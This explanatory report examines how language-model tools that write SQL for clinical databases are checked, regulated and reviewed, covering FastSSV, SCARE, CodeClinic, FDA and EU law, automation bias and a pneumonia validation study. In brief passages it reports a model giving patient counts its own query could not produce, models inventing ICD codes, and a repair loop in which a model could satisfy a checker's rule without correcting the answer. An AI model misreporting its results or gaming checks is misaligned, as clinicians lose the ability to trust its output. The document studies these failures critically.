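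Newer models still accept most flawed questions unless the prompt includes a warning. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered 1,800 questions about general-purpose databases so that each was ambiguous, contradictory or unanswerable, and gave the original and altered versions to 16 models. Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49% of the flaws, and GPT-6.1-Sol detected 42%.

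A mild warning that the question might contain an error raised these figures to 67% and 72%, and both models still wrote SQL for more than 95% of the original questions. A hospital could easily add such a warning. When a stronger prompt stated that the question was flawed, GPT-6.1-Sol noticed 93% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 35% of the original questions.

### Nobody knows what λ should be

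Song and colleagues chose penalties of 1, 4 and 9 to represent low, medium and high stakes, and the contest organizers described a penalty of 10 as moderately strict. None of these values is based on measured harm to patients, and nobody has established the right value for any clinical use.

The value of λ would have to vary with the request. In the Nottinghamshire trial, it should have been higher for the list of patients due for a medication review than for the count of semaglutide patients. It would also have to depend on how the answer is used. If a pharmacist opens the record of everyone on the metformin list, wrongly including patient 1 wastes a few minutes, but leaving out patient 4 could keep a person with failing kidneys on the drug. The Reliability Score subtracts the same λ for both errors, and it subtracts the same λ whether a count is wrong by one patient or by 521.

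λ compares the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one, so it also depends on what happens when the tool refuses. A right answer is worth a lot when the user would otherwise wait six weeks for an analyst, which lowers λ and justifies more risk, but guessing offers little benefit when an analyst can reply within the hour.

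## FastSSV and other checks on a generated query

Even a tool that refuses doubtful questions will return some wrong queries, so a hospital may want another check before anyone uses a result. FastSSV compares each query with fixed rules. *SCARE* tests whether a second language model can do the checking. In CodeClinic, a model writes a function for each clinical concept once, and the function is tested on patients for whom the correct answer is known before it is reused for later questions.

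### How FastSSV reads a query

FastSSV (Fast Semantic Static Validator) checks SQL for OMOP databases without running it. *LLMs bring flexibility to the OMOP ecosystem, but remove the guardrails*, a set of OHDSI slides by the FastSSV team, explains why OMOP users need such a check. OHDSI's older tools turn a user's choices into SQL that experts designed in advance and understand, while a language model may write different SQL each time.

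FastOMOP's GitHub page for *FastSSV* describes how the tool checks a query. An open-source program called sqlglot turns the query into a syntax tree, with branches for the columns, tables, joins and conditions. A condition such as `c.condition_concept_id = 201826` becomes a comparison with a column on one side and a number on the other. Each of FastSSV's rules then searches the tree for a particular pattern. If the pattern is there, FastSSV reports an error or a warning and suggests a fix.

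FastSSV needs no database connection, so a hospital can use it without exposing patient data. But it can't detect when a query returns no patients, or look up whether 201826 is the right code for a disease.

The page listed 11 rules in February 2026. FastOMOP's *FastSSV Rules Reference* now lists 154 in six groups, while the slides give the number as 155. The team derived the rules from SQL in OHDSI's own tools. Shihao, probably a member of the team, asked on OHDSI's forum whether anyone had already defined such rules (*Resources on SQL Query Standards for OMOP Compliance*), so there may have been no written standard to copy.

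### Three rules with failing and passing code

Under one join rule, linking two clinical tables without matching the patient is an error. The examples below are adapted from FastOMOP's, and names in them that start with a colon stand for code numbers.

```sql
-- Fails: matches on the date alone
SELECT dx.condition_concept_id, rx.drug_concept_id
FROM condition_occurrence AS dx
JOIN drug_exposure AS rx
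  ON rx.drug_exposure_start_date = dx.condition_start_date;

-- Passes: matches on the patient
SELECT dx.condition_concept_id, rx.drug_concept_id
FROM condition_occurrence AS dx
JOIN drug_exposure AS rx ON rx.person_id = dx.person_id;
```

The failing query would pair a patient diagnosed on 15 January 2020 with a different patient who started a drug that day. Hardly any clinical question would require such a pairing, so a fixed rule works well here.

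A rule from the group on particular tables warns when a query averages test results that may be in different units.

```sql
-- Fails: may mix units
SELECT AVG(value_as_number)
FROM measurement
WHERE measurement_concept_id = :glucose;

-- Passes: uses one unit
SELECT AVG(value_as_number)
FROM measurement
WHERE measurement_concept_id = :glucose
  AND unit_concept_id = :mmol_per_litre;
```

Glucose levels of 5.5 mmol/L and 100 mg/dL are almost the same, but the average of the two numbers is 52.75. The passing query avoids mixing units by leaving out every result in mg/dL, which could remove all of one laboratory's patients. FastOMOP also suggests converting the results to one unit, which would keep those patients.

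The group of rules on standard concepts includes one about counting drugs by active ingredient. OMOP has separate codes for metformin, for a 500 mg metformin tablet and for each brand.

```sql
-- Fails: counts each formulation separately
SELECT product.concept_name AS ingredient, COUNT(*) AS patients
FROM drug_exposure AS rx
JOIN concept AS product ON product.concept_id = rx.drug_concept_id
WHERE product.concept_class_id = 'Clinical Drug'
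GROUP BY product.concept_name;

-- Passes: groups products under their ingredient
SELECT base.concept_name AS ingredient,
       COUNT(DISTINCT rx.person_id) AS patients
FROM drug_exposure AS rx
JOIN concept_ancestor AS link
  ON link.descendant_concept_id = rx.drug_concept_id
JOIN concept AS base ON base.concept_id = link.ancestor_concept_id
WHERE base.concept_class_id = 'Ingredient'
GROUP BY base.concept_name;
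```

FastOMOP gives a second passing version, which changes 'Clinical Drug' to 'Ingredient' in the failing query. That version keeps only records coded as the bare ingredient. It misses every prescription coded as a particular tablet, so a query can pass this rule and still miss most of the people on metformin.

### The team's diabetes and metformin example

In the slides, a clinician asks a model to "Find patients with type 2 diabetes on metformin" in a database of 27 patients. The model writes a query equivalent to this one:

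```sql
SELECT dx.person_id
FROM condition_occurrence AS dx
JOIN drug_exposure AS rx
  ON rx.person_id = dx.person_id
WHERE dx.condition_source_concept_id = 201826
  AND dx.condition_start_date >= '2015-01-01';
```

It then reports 13 patients with diabetes, 11 of them currently on metformin.

The team points out two faults. One is that the query looks for 201826, the standard code for type 2 diabetes, in `condition_source_concept_id`. OMOP uses that column for the code of the hospital's original entry and keeps the standard code in `condition_concept_id`. If the hospital records diagnoses in ICD-10, the query will find nobody.

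The date filter also ignores the observation period, which is the time during which the database is expected to hold a patient's records. Events outside that period may appear in the data, but the record around them is likely to be incomplete. This version corrects both faults:

```sql
SELECT dx.person_id
FROM condition_occurrence AS dx
JOIN drug_exposure AS rx
  ON rx.person_id = dx.person_id
JOIN observation_period AS obs
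  ON obs.person_id = dx.person_id
 AND dx.condition_start_date BETWEEN obs.observation_period_start_date
                                 AND obs.observation_period_end_date
WHERE dx.condition_concept_id = 201826
  AND dx.condition_start_date >= '2015-01-01';
```

The corrected query still doesn't find patients on metformin. It joins the drug table but never specifies a drug, so a diabetic patient whose only prescription was for an antibiotic would be on the list. It needs another condition:

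```sql
  AND rx.drug_concept_id IN (
      SELECT link.descendant_concept_id
      FROM concept_ancestor AS link
      WHERE link.ancestor_concept_id = :metformin)
```

No rule in FastOMOP's list requires a query to name a drug, and such a rule would be wrong for some questions. Without the extra condition, the query would be a reasonable start for finding diabetic patients with any drug on record. FastSSV receives only the SQL, so it can't check the query against the clinician's question.

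A new rule could catch this mistake by flagging any query that uses only the patient's number from the drug table. But if the model had filtered on insulin instead of metformin, nothing in the SQL would look unusual.

The date filter has a similar problem, because the clinician never mentioned 2015. FastSSV's rule checks how a query applies a date limit, but not whether the question called for one. The corrected query therefore still leaves out a patient whose only diabetes entry dates from 2012. The query also ignores each prescription's end date, so it can't show who takes the drug now.

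The model's answer doesn't follow from its query either, because a single list of patient numbers can't show both that 13 people have diabetes and that 11 of them take metformin. The figures may be only illustrative, but a clinician who saw the answer without the SQL couldn't notice the mismatch.

### Missed faults and false alarms

The slides and FastOMOP's documentation give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for FastSSV. Measuring these rates would require running FastSSV on queries that experts had already judged, such as the 30 from Vanderbilt.

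The documentation shows how FastSSV could miss a serious fault. In February, FastSSV had a rule against searching for a general code without the more specific codes beneath it, the mistake that the Asan researchers suspected in their type 2 diabetes query. The current 154 rules do not include it.

A suggested fix can also leave the problem in place. In February, FastSSV warned that a search for two condition codes ignored records with code 0, which OMOP gives to entries that could not be mapped to a standard code. It suggested requiring the code to be greater than 0. Both codes were already greater than 0, so the fix would clear the warning without changing the result. The unmapped records, which make up 10% to 30% of events in some datasets, would still be missing.

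Another rule warns when a query uses a left join and then filters out the blanks that the join was meant to keep. Suppose the longer metformin query from earlier had ended with `WHERE e.result < 30`, which drops patient 5, who has no eGFR. FastSSV advises using an ordinary join or moving the filter into the join. An ordinary join would still drop patient 5. Moving the filter would bring back patient 5, but it would also list patient 1 as having no eGFR on record. The right repair is to add `OR e.result IS NULL`, but choosing it requires knowing that the clinic wants to see untested patients.

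These examples matter because a hospital might send FastSSV's messages back to the model that wrote the query. A repair loop like EHRAgent's could then revise a query even when the database reports no error, but the model might satisfy FastSSV's rule without correcting the answer.

### SCARE, a test of a second model as checker

A second language model can read the question as well as the SQL, so it could detect the missing metformin condition. *SCARE*, which Lee and colleagues released in November 2025, tests how well models do this. Each of its 4,200 cases pairs a question about MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV or eICU with a proposed SQL query from one of seven query-writing systems.

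The cases are split equally among four types. The checker should keep a correct query, repair a wrong one, flag an ambiguous question for clarification and reject an unanswerable question. In one case that needed repair, the proposed query answered "How many people were admitted to the hospital?" by counting admissions, and the checker had to change it to count each person once. The checker also receives the table descriptions, some guidance on writing SQL and the proposed query's result.

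Lee and colleagues compared several ways to organize the checks on a generated query. The simplest uses one prompt for everything. The two-stage method first decides whether the question is answerable and checks the SQL only if it is. A combined method passes the first stage's reasoning to a checker that verifies its own output and can try again.

| Model and method | Correct queries still right | Wrong queries repaired | Ambiguous questions detected | Unanswerable questions detected |
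|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 97.9% | 49.6% | 31.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two stages | 80.4% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 95.9% | 53.8% | 39.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, one prompt | 95.7% | 62.6% | 44.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, two stages | 82.4% | 55.1% | 73.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, combined | 88.8% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 88.1% |

With a single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash spoiled 2.1% of the correct queries, mostly by rewriting them to give a wrong result. The two-stage method spoiled 19.6%, but nearly all of these were refusals, which are usually less harmful than a wrong result.

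With one prompt, two open models lost many more of the correct queries, again mostly by rewriting them incorrectly. Llama 3.3 70B lost 39.6% and Qwen3-32B lost 49.0%. When a verification step let them try again, the losses fell to 2.9% and 2.2%. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy should therefore not rely on a single attempt.

Whether a checker helps overall depends on how good the original queries are. If a tool answers 70 of 100 answerable questions correctly, a checker with GPT-5 mini's one-prompt rates would spoil about 3 of those answers and repair about 19 of the 30 wrong ones. If the tool answered 95 correctly, the checker would spoil about 4 and repair about 3. A better tool's remaining errors would probably also be harder to repair. A hospital with an accurate tool might do better to have the checker flag suspect queries for a person to review instead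 of rewriting them.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best method for large structural errors repaired 30.8% of them, compared with 58.8% of errors in joins and grouping. Models sometimes did not follow written guidance, such as an instruction to use the earliest diagnosis date, and sometimes invented ICD codes.

Vague questions also led to pointless repairs. When the whole question was "Albumin?" and the proposed query returned nothing, a model could rewrite the query to return the word "albumin" from the list of tests. The output was no longer empty, but it gave the user no test result.

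*SCARE* counts a query as correct if its result matches a reference query's result, so a wrong query can pass by coincidence. For example, the partly repaired metformin query from earlier would pass if the question asked only for the number of patients. The models tested are also old now, and current ones would probably do better.

### CodeClinic and its library of tested functions

FastSSV and a second model have to check every new query. In *CodeClinic*, Ossowski, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write Python functions for 63 clinical concepts, such as sepsis or kidney injury stage, so that the code for later questions could reuse them. ClinQueryAgent also reuses definitions, but people in the local health service wrote those.

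For each concept, a model summarizes medical literature into a definition with thresholds and time windows. An agent then reads this definition, explores MIMIC-IV and writes a function that calculates the concept for any patient. New functions can call earlier ones. For example, the sepsis function can call the function for SOFA, the organ failure score.

A second agent then uses the function to answer about 100 questions with known answers. If at least 90% of its answers are right, the function joins the library. Otherwise the first agent sees the errors and tries again, up to 100 times by default.

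Without the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53.1% of the test questions correctly. Its accuracy was 58.4% for concepts taken directly from the records and 41.1% for concepts that depended on several others. For a small Qwen model, the library raised accuracy from 38.1% to 45.3% and cut the text processed per question by about 23%. Elsewhere, the paper reports an accuracy of 21.0% without the library for what appears to be the same model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

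An accuracy of 45.3% is far below the 90% target for the functions. Either many functions missed the target or the small model often failed to use them properly. The published procedure keeps the best function it has found even if none reaches 90%. A function that meets the target may also be less accurate than its score, because getting 90 of 100 cases right is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 83% to 94%, and the agent may have adjusted the function to those same cases many times.

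Ossowski and colleagues also tested the library on 2,000 intensive care stays. Every four hours, each model had to decide whether to escalate the patient's care. Most models made more correct decisions with the library. But escalation was the right choice in 77% of these decisions. A tool that always escalated would therefore have done about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the library, which was right 76.2% of the time. Some of the improvement could come from escalating more often.

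### What the labelled cases cost

The researchers didn't need anyone to label cases by hand, so they give no labelling cost. They took the answers from tables that existing, community-checked SQL had already calculated from MIMIC-IV. Generating a function took about 20 hours on a graphics processor.

A hospital without such tables would need clinicians to label cases by reading patients' records. If each case took ten minutes, 100 cases would take about 17 hours, and 100 cases for each of the 63 concepts would take more than 1,000 hours. If the hospital already had reliable SQL for a concept, it could use that instead. CodeClinic's method would therefore be most useful for concepts that nobody has yet coded in SQL, but those are also the concepts for which labeling would take the most clinician time.

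Reusing a function can spread the work over many questions. It also makes a fault easier to trace, since the hospital can correct one function and rerun it to find the affected patients, much as TPP did after the QRISK2 errors. But until someone notices the fault, every answer that uses the function may be wrong.

### What each check counts as correct

The three checks can disagree about the same query because they compare it with different things.

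| Check | Standard of correctness | Would it catch the missing metformin condition? |
|---|---|---|
| FastSSV | OMOP conventions | No, because it doesn't see the question |
| Second model, as in *SCARE* | A reference query's result in the test; the model's own judgment in live use | Possibly, but the models in the table repaired only 43% to 64% of wrong queries |
| Tested function, as in CodeClinic | Answers for about 100 labelled cases | Probably, if the cases include enough diabetic patients who don't take metformin |

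The standard can be wrong. M4Bench's reference code gives an organ a normal SOFA score when its measurements are missing. If the code behind CodeClinic's labels does the same, a function that treated those patients as untested would score lower despite handling missing data more carefully. Chart review (reading patients' full records by hand) could reveal such a problem.

FastSSV is the easiest of the three to add, since it needs no labels or patient data and always gives the same result for the same query. A hospital could run it on every query and reserve labelled cases, which are expensive, for definitions that staff use often, such as who counts as being on metformin.

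## The legal test that a clinician can review the basis of an answer

Automated checks such as FastSSV leave many wrong answers for the user to catch, and US law also relies on the user. Software that supports medical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, a health care professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Congress created this exemption in 2016, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

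### The four conditions

The exemption applies to each function of a product separately. According to the U.S. Code, a function has to meet four conditions:

- **No images or signals.** It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
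- **Recommendations to a professional.** It supports or advises a health care professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review.** It lets that professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend them to "rely primarily" on it when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on 6 January, reissued it on 29 January with a small correction, and lists it as final. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

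A query tool can fail the condition on signals. One stored laboratory result counts as medical information, but repeated measurements can count as a pattern. The FDA regards software as a device if it uses a day's troponin readings to estimate the size of a heart attack, or hourly oxygen and pulse readings from a patient's record to detect deterioration. A tool that accepts any question could therefore become a device when a user types a new one. Under the law, device status depends on what the maker intends, but the guidance gives no example of a tool that writes new code for each question.

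The condition on recommendations used to be a problem for software that gave only a single recommendation. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise qualifies. Advice to stop metformin at an eGFR of 24 might fit this policy, since the drug's label contraindicates its use at that level.

### What the professional has to be able to review

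To let clinicians independently review the basis of an answer, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how the maker developed and validated it, and how it applied its logic to the patient in question. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. Makers can take another approach if it still lets clinicians review the basis of the answer, and some may need to test with users whether their software allows this.

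In one of the FDA's examples, exempt software suggests treatments for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline and lists any expected data that are missing. In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases, but the doctor can't see which information it took from the record or what most influenced its advice.

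By this standard, a bare list of patients on metformin with a low eGFR would probably fail. A list that showed the prescription and dated eGFR result for each patient, and marked patient 5 as untested, would come much closer to passing. Adding only the SQL to the bare list might not be enough, because the FDA expects the intended user to understand the explanation.

When a model writes a new query for each question, it is unclear what counts as the "algorithm". A maker could report that its tool answered 94% of test questions correctly, but a doctor could not tell from that figure whether today's query is correct. If the query is the algorithm, nobody has validated it when the doctor first reads the answer.

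The FDA also holds that software for time-critical decisions fails the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check it. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the US law firm Covington, notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical". The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

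The condition requires the maker to make review possible, but it doesn't require anyone to show that professionals review answers or catch errors when they do.

### Three uses of the same tool

If a US clinic asks how many of its patients take metformin so that it can budget for kidney tests, the count probably doesn't need the decision-support exemption. A separate exemption covers administrative support, including "business analytics" and "population health management", and has no review condition. The law lets the FDA bring some exempt functions back under regulation if they are likely to cause serious harm, but administrative functions are not among them. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) describes the power as if it included them. The law is therefore least strict about counts, although no individual doctor or patient can see when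 a count is wrong.

If the clinic asks for names instead, to recall patients with a low eGFR, the legal position is less clear. The list could count as population health management, but it also singles out people whose treatment may need to change. The FDA's 2019 guidance treats flagging out-of-range results or ranking patients by clinical status as analysing data, so software that does either can't use the exemption for displaying laboratory results. The FDA would exempt some decision-support functions, including reminders to order HbA1c tests and warnings about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. A metformin list resembles both. It would probably not be regulated, but whether anyone has to be able to review it depends on which exemption applies.

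The decision-support exemption also requires that the advice go to someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or similar body to provide health care. A practice manager like the one in Nottinghamshire who wanted a list for medication reviews would probably not qualify in the US, so the tool's maker would have to rely on the administrative exemption.

Finally, a doctor might ask for the latest eGFR of the patient in the room. Software that only displays a stored result is exempt, again with no review condition. But a model has to choose which test and date to show, and it is legally unclear whether that is display or analysis. If the tool adds "stop metformin", that is a recommendation, and the tool has to meet all four conditions to be exempt. In an emergency it would probably be a device. A ten-minute appointment leaves little time to study a query, even when it isn't an emergency.

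### How often doctors accept wrong advice

The review condition assumes that professionals who can see the basis of a recommendation will use their own judgement. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA says in the guidance that this bias gets worse when people are in a hurry.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced.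 These radiologists could see the whole image, which is much more information than a doctor has when a tool returns a count of 771 patients.

Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received advice without errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

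Every group in the trial received AI advice, so part of the gap may reflect help to the other group rather than harm from the errors. But the error group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the averages cover all six, as they seem to, the difference on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

Showing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from a tool called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's output, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

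In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. The table shows how often doctors kept their own correct answer.

| Doctor's view of CORA's sources | Cases | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported CORA's answer | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
| At least one source supported it | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |

The numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by CORA may have been more inclined to think that a source supported it. Still, the result is worrying for query tools, because SQL that mentions metformin and eGFR looks like good support for a list of patients on metformin with a low eGFR, even if the query ignores dates.

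Other forms of explanation have not reliably helped either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

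Doctors may be less easily led in ordinary practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not distinguish notes doctors wrote after a chatbot's help from notes written without it. But this analysis did not examine how doctors responded to wrong advice, so it can't show whether they would have noticed an error.

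### People checking SQL that a model wrote

Song and colleagues note that clinicians are rarely in a position to audit generated SQL. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how many errors clinicians catch in it, so the diagnostic experiments are indirect evidence, as are two studies of people who know SQL but weren't working with patient records.

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) tested 20 analysts and graduate students on 12 questions about books, geography and US legislators. Half of them wrote SQL by hand. The others used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, which displayed its SQL beside the question and let them edit it. The tool users worked 31% faster but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. The accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it narrows from 18 points to 14 when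 one user whose tool kept timing out is excluded.

Of the 65 wrong answers from tool users, 34 were silent errors. People who wrote their own SQL made 26 silent errors, so they also need someone to check their work.

For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten tool users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted people such as Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21. The users could see the search condition, which was far shorter than most clinical queries. A similar search probably led ClinQueryAgent to match PERT to pertuzumab. Ipeirotis and Zheng also found that positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a right answer, so a user's confidence is a poor substitute for a check.

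Newer models help, but people still miss errors. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to repair SQL that they knew was faulty. Each had up to 20 minutes per query and could use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, on three of the four tasks. With ChatGPT, they completed 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of those repairs were correct. GPT-5.4 alone repaired 90% to 100% of the queries.

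This is partly because participants told ChatGPT too little. Of the 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 included neither the task's requirements nor a description of the table. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. Across the tasks, participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes working out what the query and task meant and only 1.3 minutes verifying a repair.

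The researchers chose queries that even experts would find difficult, so people might do better with simple ones. Unlike these participants, though, a clinician would have no warning that the query was wrong, which would make the task harder.

### What a tool could show

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) reports that some analysts check a model's work mainly by following the procedure, such as the code, while others mainly inspect the data. A tool can support either approach. The table applies five kinds of display to the short metformin query, which accepted old eGFR results and prescriptions that had been stopped, listed patient 2 twice, and missed the combination tablet and the untested patient.

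| Display | What the user would see | Faults it could reveal | Faults it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | The SQL | All five, if the reader knows SQL, the tables and the drug | All five from most clinicians |
| Plain-language restatement | "Patients prescribed metformin who have had an eGFR below 30" | Old results and stopped prescriptions, because "now" and "latest" are missing | Duplicate, combination tablet, untested patient |
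| Logical expression | "Metformin AND eGFR below 30" | A wrong drug or test, though this query has neither | Probably all five |
| Patient counts at each step | 4 patients prescribed metformin, 3 with an eGFR, 3 with one below 30; 4 rows returned | Duplicate and untested patient | Old result, stopped prescription, combination tablet |
| Sample records | Prescriptions and eGFR results for patients 1, 2 and 3 | Old result and stopped prescription | Patients 4 and 5, who aren't on the list |

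A correct patient count can hide errors in a query. The query's first count, four, matches the number of patients who take metformin now, but only because two errors cancel out: the query wrongly included patient 3 and missed patient 4.

A plain-language restatement of a query helps only if it describes the code. If a model writes the restatement from the original question, it may say "patients now on metformin whose latest eGFR is below 30", which is what the clinician wanted but not what the query does. ClinQueryAgent's logical expressions avoid this problem because ordinary software compiles them into SQL. This supports its developers' claim that queries are easy to verify, but only for the parts of a definition that the expression shows.

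Sample records should include some patients the query left out. If the tool also showed people with a low eGFR who weren't on the list, the clinician could open patient 4's record and find the combination tablet. These records, together with a faithful restatement and the counts, would expose all five faults. Checking would be slower with thousands of patients, and a small sample could easily miss a rare error.

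Studies of such displays have had mixed results. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a 30-person test of SQLucid, which links an editable plain-language explanation to the matching parts of the SQL. Users completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% with two older tools. Ning and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a dialogue with the user brought no significant overall gain over editing the SQL directly, and that the dialogue often introduced new errors.

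### Review by a trained analyst

A hospital could argue that the user doesn't have to catch these errors because a trained analyst can review the query first. That is a different safeguard from review by the user. An analyst who knows the hospital's tables can run test cases, look up the codes and compare the result with an earlier report, without having to treat a patient at the same time.

The two SQL studies don't show that this would fail. Their participants could read SQL but worked with unfamiliar databases, whereas a hospital analyst would know that the pharmacy records metformin under several names. But the analyst might not know whether a doctor wants patients who take metformin today or anyone who took it this year, so the doctor still has to confirm the definition.

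Analyst review would not by itself meet the US condition, which requires that the professional who receives the recommendation can review its basis. It would also bring back some of the delay that these tools are meant to remove. If the 31% time saving in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study carried over, a typical request at Northwestern would still take an analyst about 5.5 to 8 hours. Analyst time is best spent on recall lists and definitions that staff will reuse, because a doctor can check a single value, such as one patient's latest eGFR, in the chart in seconds.

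### How the UK and the EU divide the duties

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, which have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a product and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. They must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. NHS England has been reviewing the 2018 versions of both standards.

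For a metformin tool, the maker might log missed combination tablets as a hazard and display the drug names as a precaution. The hospital would then have to consider whether its staff would read those names and what to do if they didn't. A hospital that builds its own tool has both sets of duties. The tool may also be a medical device under separate UK regulations, which the MHRA enforces.

EU device law has no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis of its answers. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The maker must also provide clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale. EU guidance excludes simple searches and software that isn't meant to benefit individual patients, so the law probably doesn't cover a planning count and might not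 cover an eGFR lookup. It probably does cover a metformin recall list. In 2017, under the previous device law, the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks a patient's data for contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need an independent assessment. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The hospital must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep its logs for at least six months.

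These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The AI Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. A month later, the Commission proposed changes to device law that would remove most of the act's direct requirements for medical devices.

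## A pneumonia study and what validation of a query requires

A hospital can tell whether a query found the right patients only by comparing its answer with a more reliable one. Hripcsak and colleagues could make such a comparison in their 2011 study, which found that many patients who met a careful definition of pneumonia did not have it. Fine and colleagues had published a severity index in 1997 for pneumonia caught outside hospital. The index sorts patients into five classes, from I (least severe) to V (most severe), to help doctors decide whom to admit. Fine's team reported the death rate in each class, using data that people had collected patient by patient.

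Hripcsak and colleagues repeated this work with records from New York-Presbyterian Hospital for 1996 to 1999, but used software to read them. They found 49,642 cases with some indication of pneumonia, which could be a diagnosis code, a mention in the discharge summary or suggestive findings in a chest X-ray report. They then required X-ray evidence and at least one matching symptom or sign, and excluded patients with evidence of HIV, a recent hospital stay or a recent episode of pneumonia. This left 18,715 cases.

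The death rates roughly followed Fine's, but in every class his figure was outside the 95% confidence interval of the new estimate. Patients in class I, who should have been the healthiest, died at almost twice the rate of those in class II.

When the researchers read charts, they found that many patients had something else, such as a cardiac arrest, cystic fibrosis or a tear in the aorta. Many patients assigned to class I should have been in class III or higher, and several of them had been in intensive care. When someone arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department, staff spent little time recording symptoms, so the record the software processed resembled that of a healthy person who had died.

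### How a few deaths moved the result

Few patients in class I die, so misclassifying a few deaths can change its death rate a lot. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 true class I patients die, a rate of 0.2%. If ten patients who died in the emergency department are wrongly added to the class, they make up only about 1% of the group but raise its death rate sixfold, to 12 in 1,010, or 1.2%.

The researchers next required a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for inpatients, a discharge summary. This left 1,935 cases, about a tenth of the cohort. Death rates in these cases did not differ significantly from Fine's, although the rate in class I was still slightly higher than in class II.

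The closer match doesn't prove the narrower query was better in every way. Very short stays did not require a discharge summary, so the filter removed patients who died immediately after arriving, including some who had pneumonia. Hripcsak and colleagues suspect that this lowered the death rate in class V. Fine also studied different patients, so similar death rates can't show that each patient in the new cohort had pneumonia. Without Fine's figures, the researchers would have found it hard to tell whether to trust their results.

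They recommend reading charts at the "edges", meaning the most and least severe cases and those that most affect the result, such as deaths. In the invented example, reading the charts of all 12 patients who died would reveal the ten misplaced ones. A random sample of 50 charts would miss all ten about 60% of the time. For a query about average length of stay, the longest stays deserve the same attention.

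*Using discordance to improve classification in narrative clinical databases* (2007), the earlier study of the same pneumonia data, describes another way to choose charts. Software groups similar cases and flags groups in which the query gives different answers. The query was more likely to be wrong about flagged cases, but the correlation was only moderate (0.45). Charts chosen in either way help find faults but aren't typical, so estimating a query's overall accuracy still requires a random sample.

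### Checking the patients a query left out

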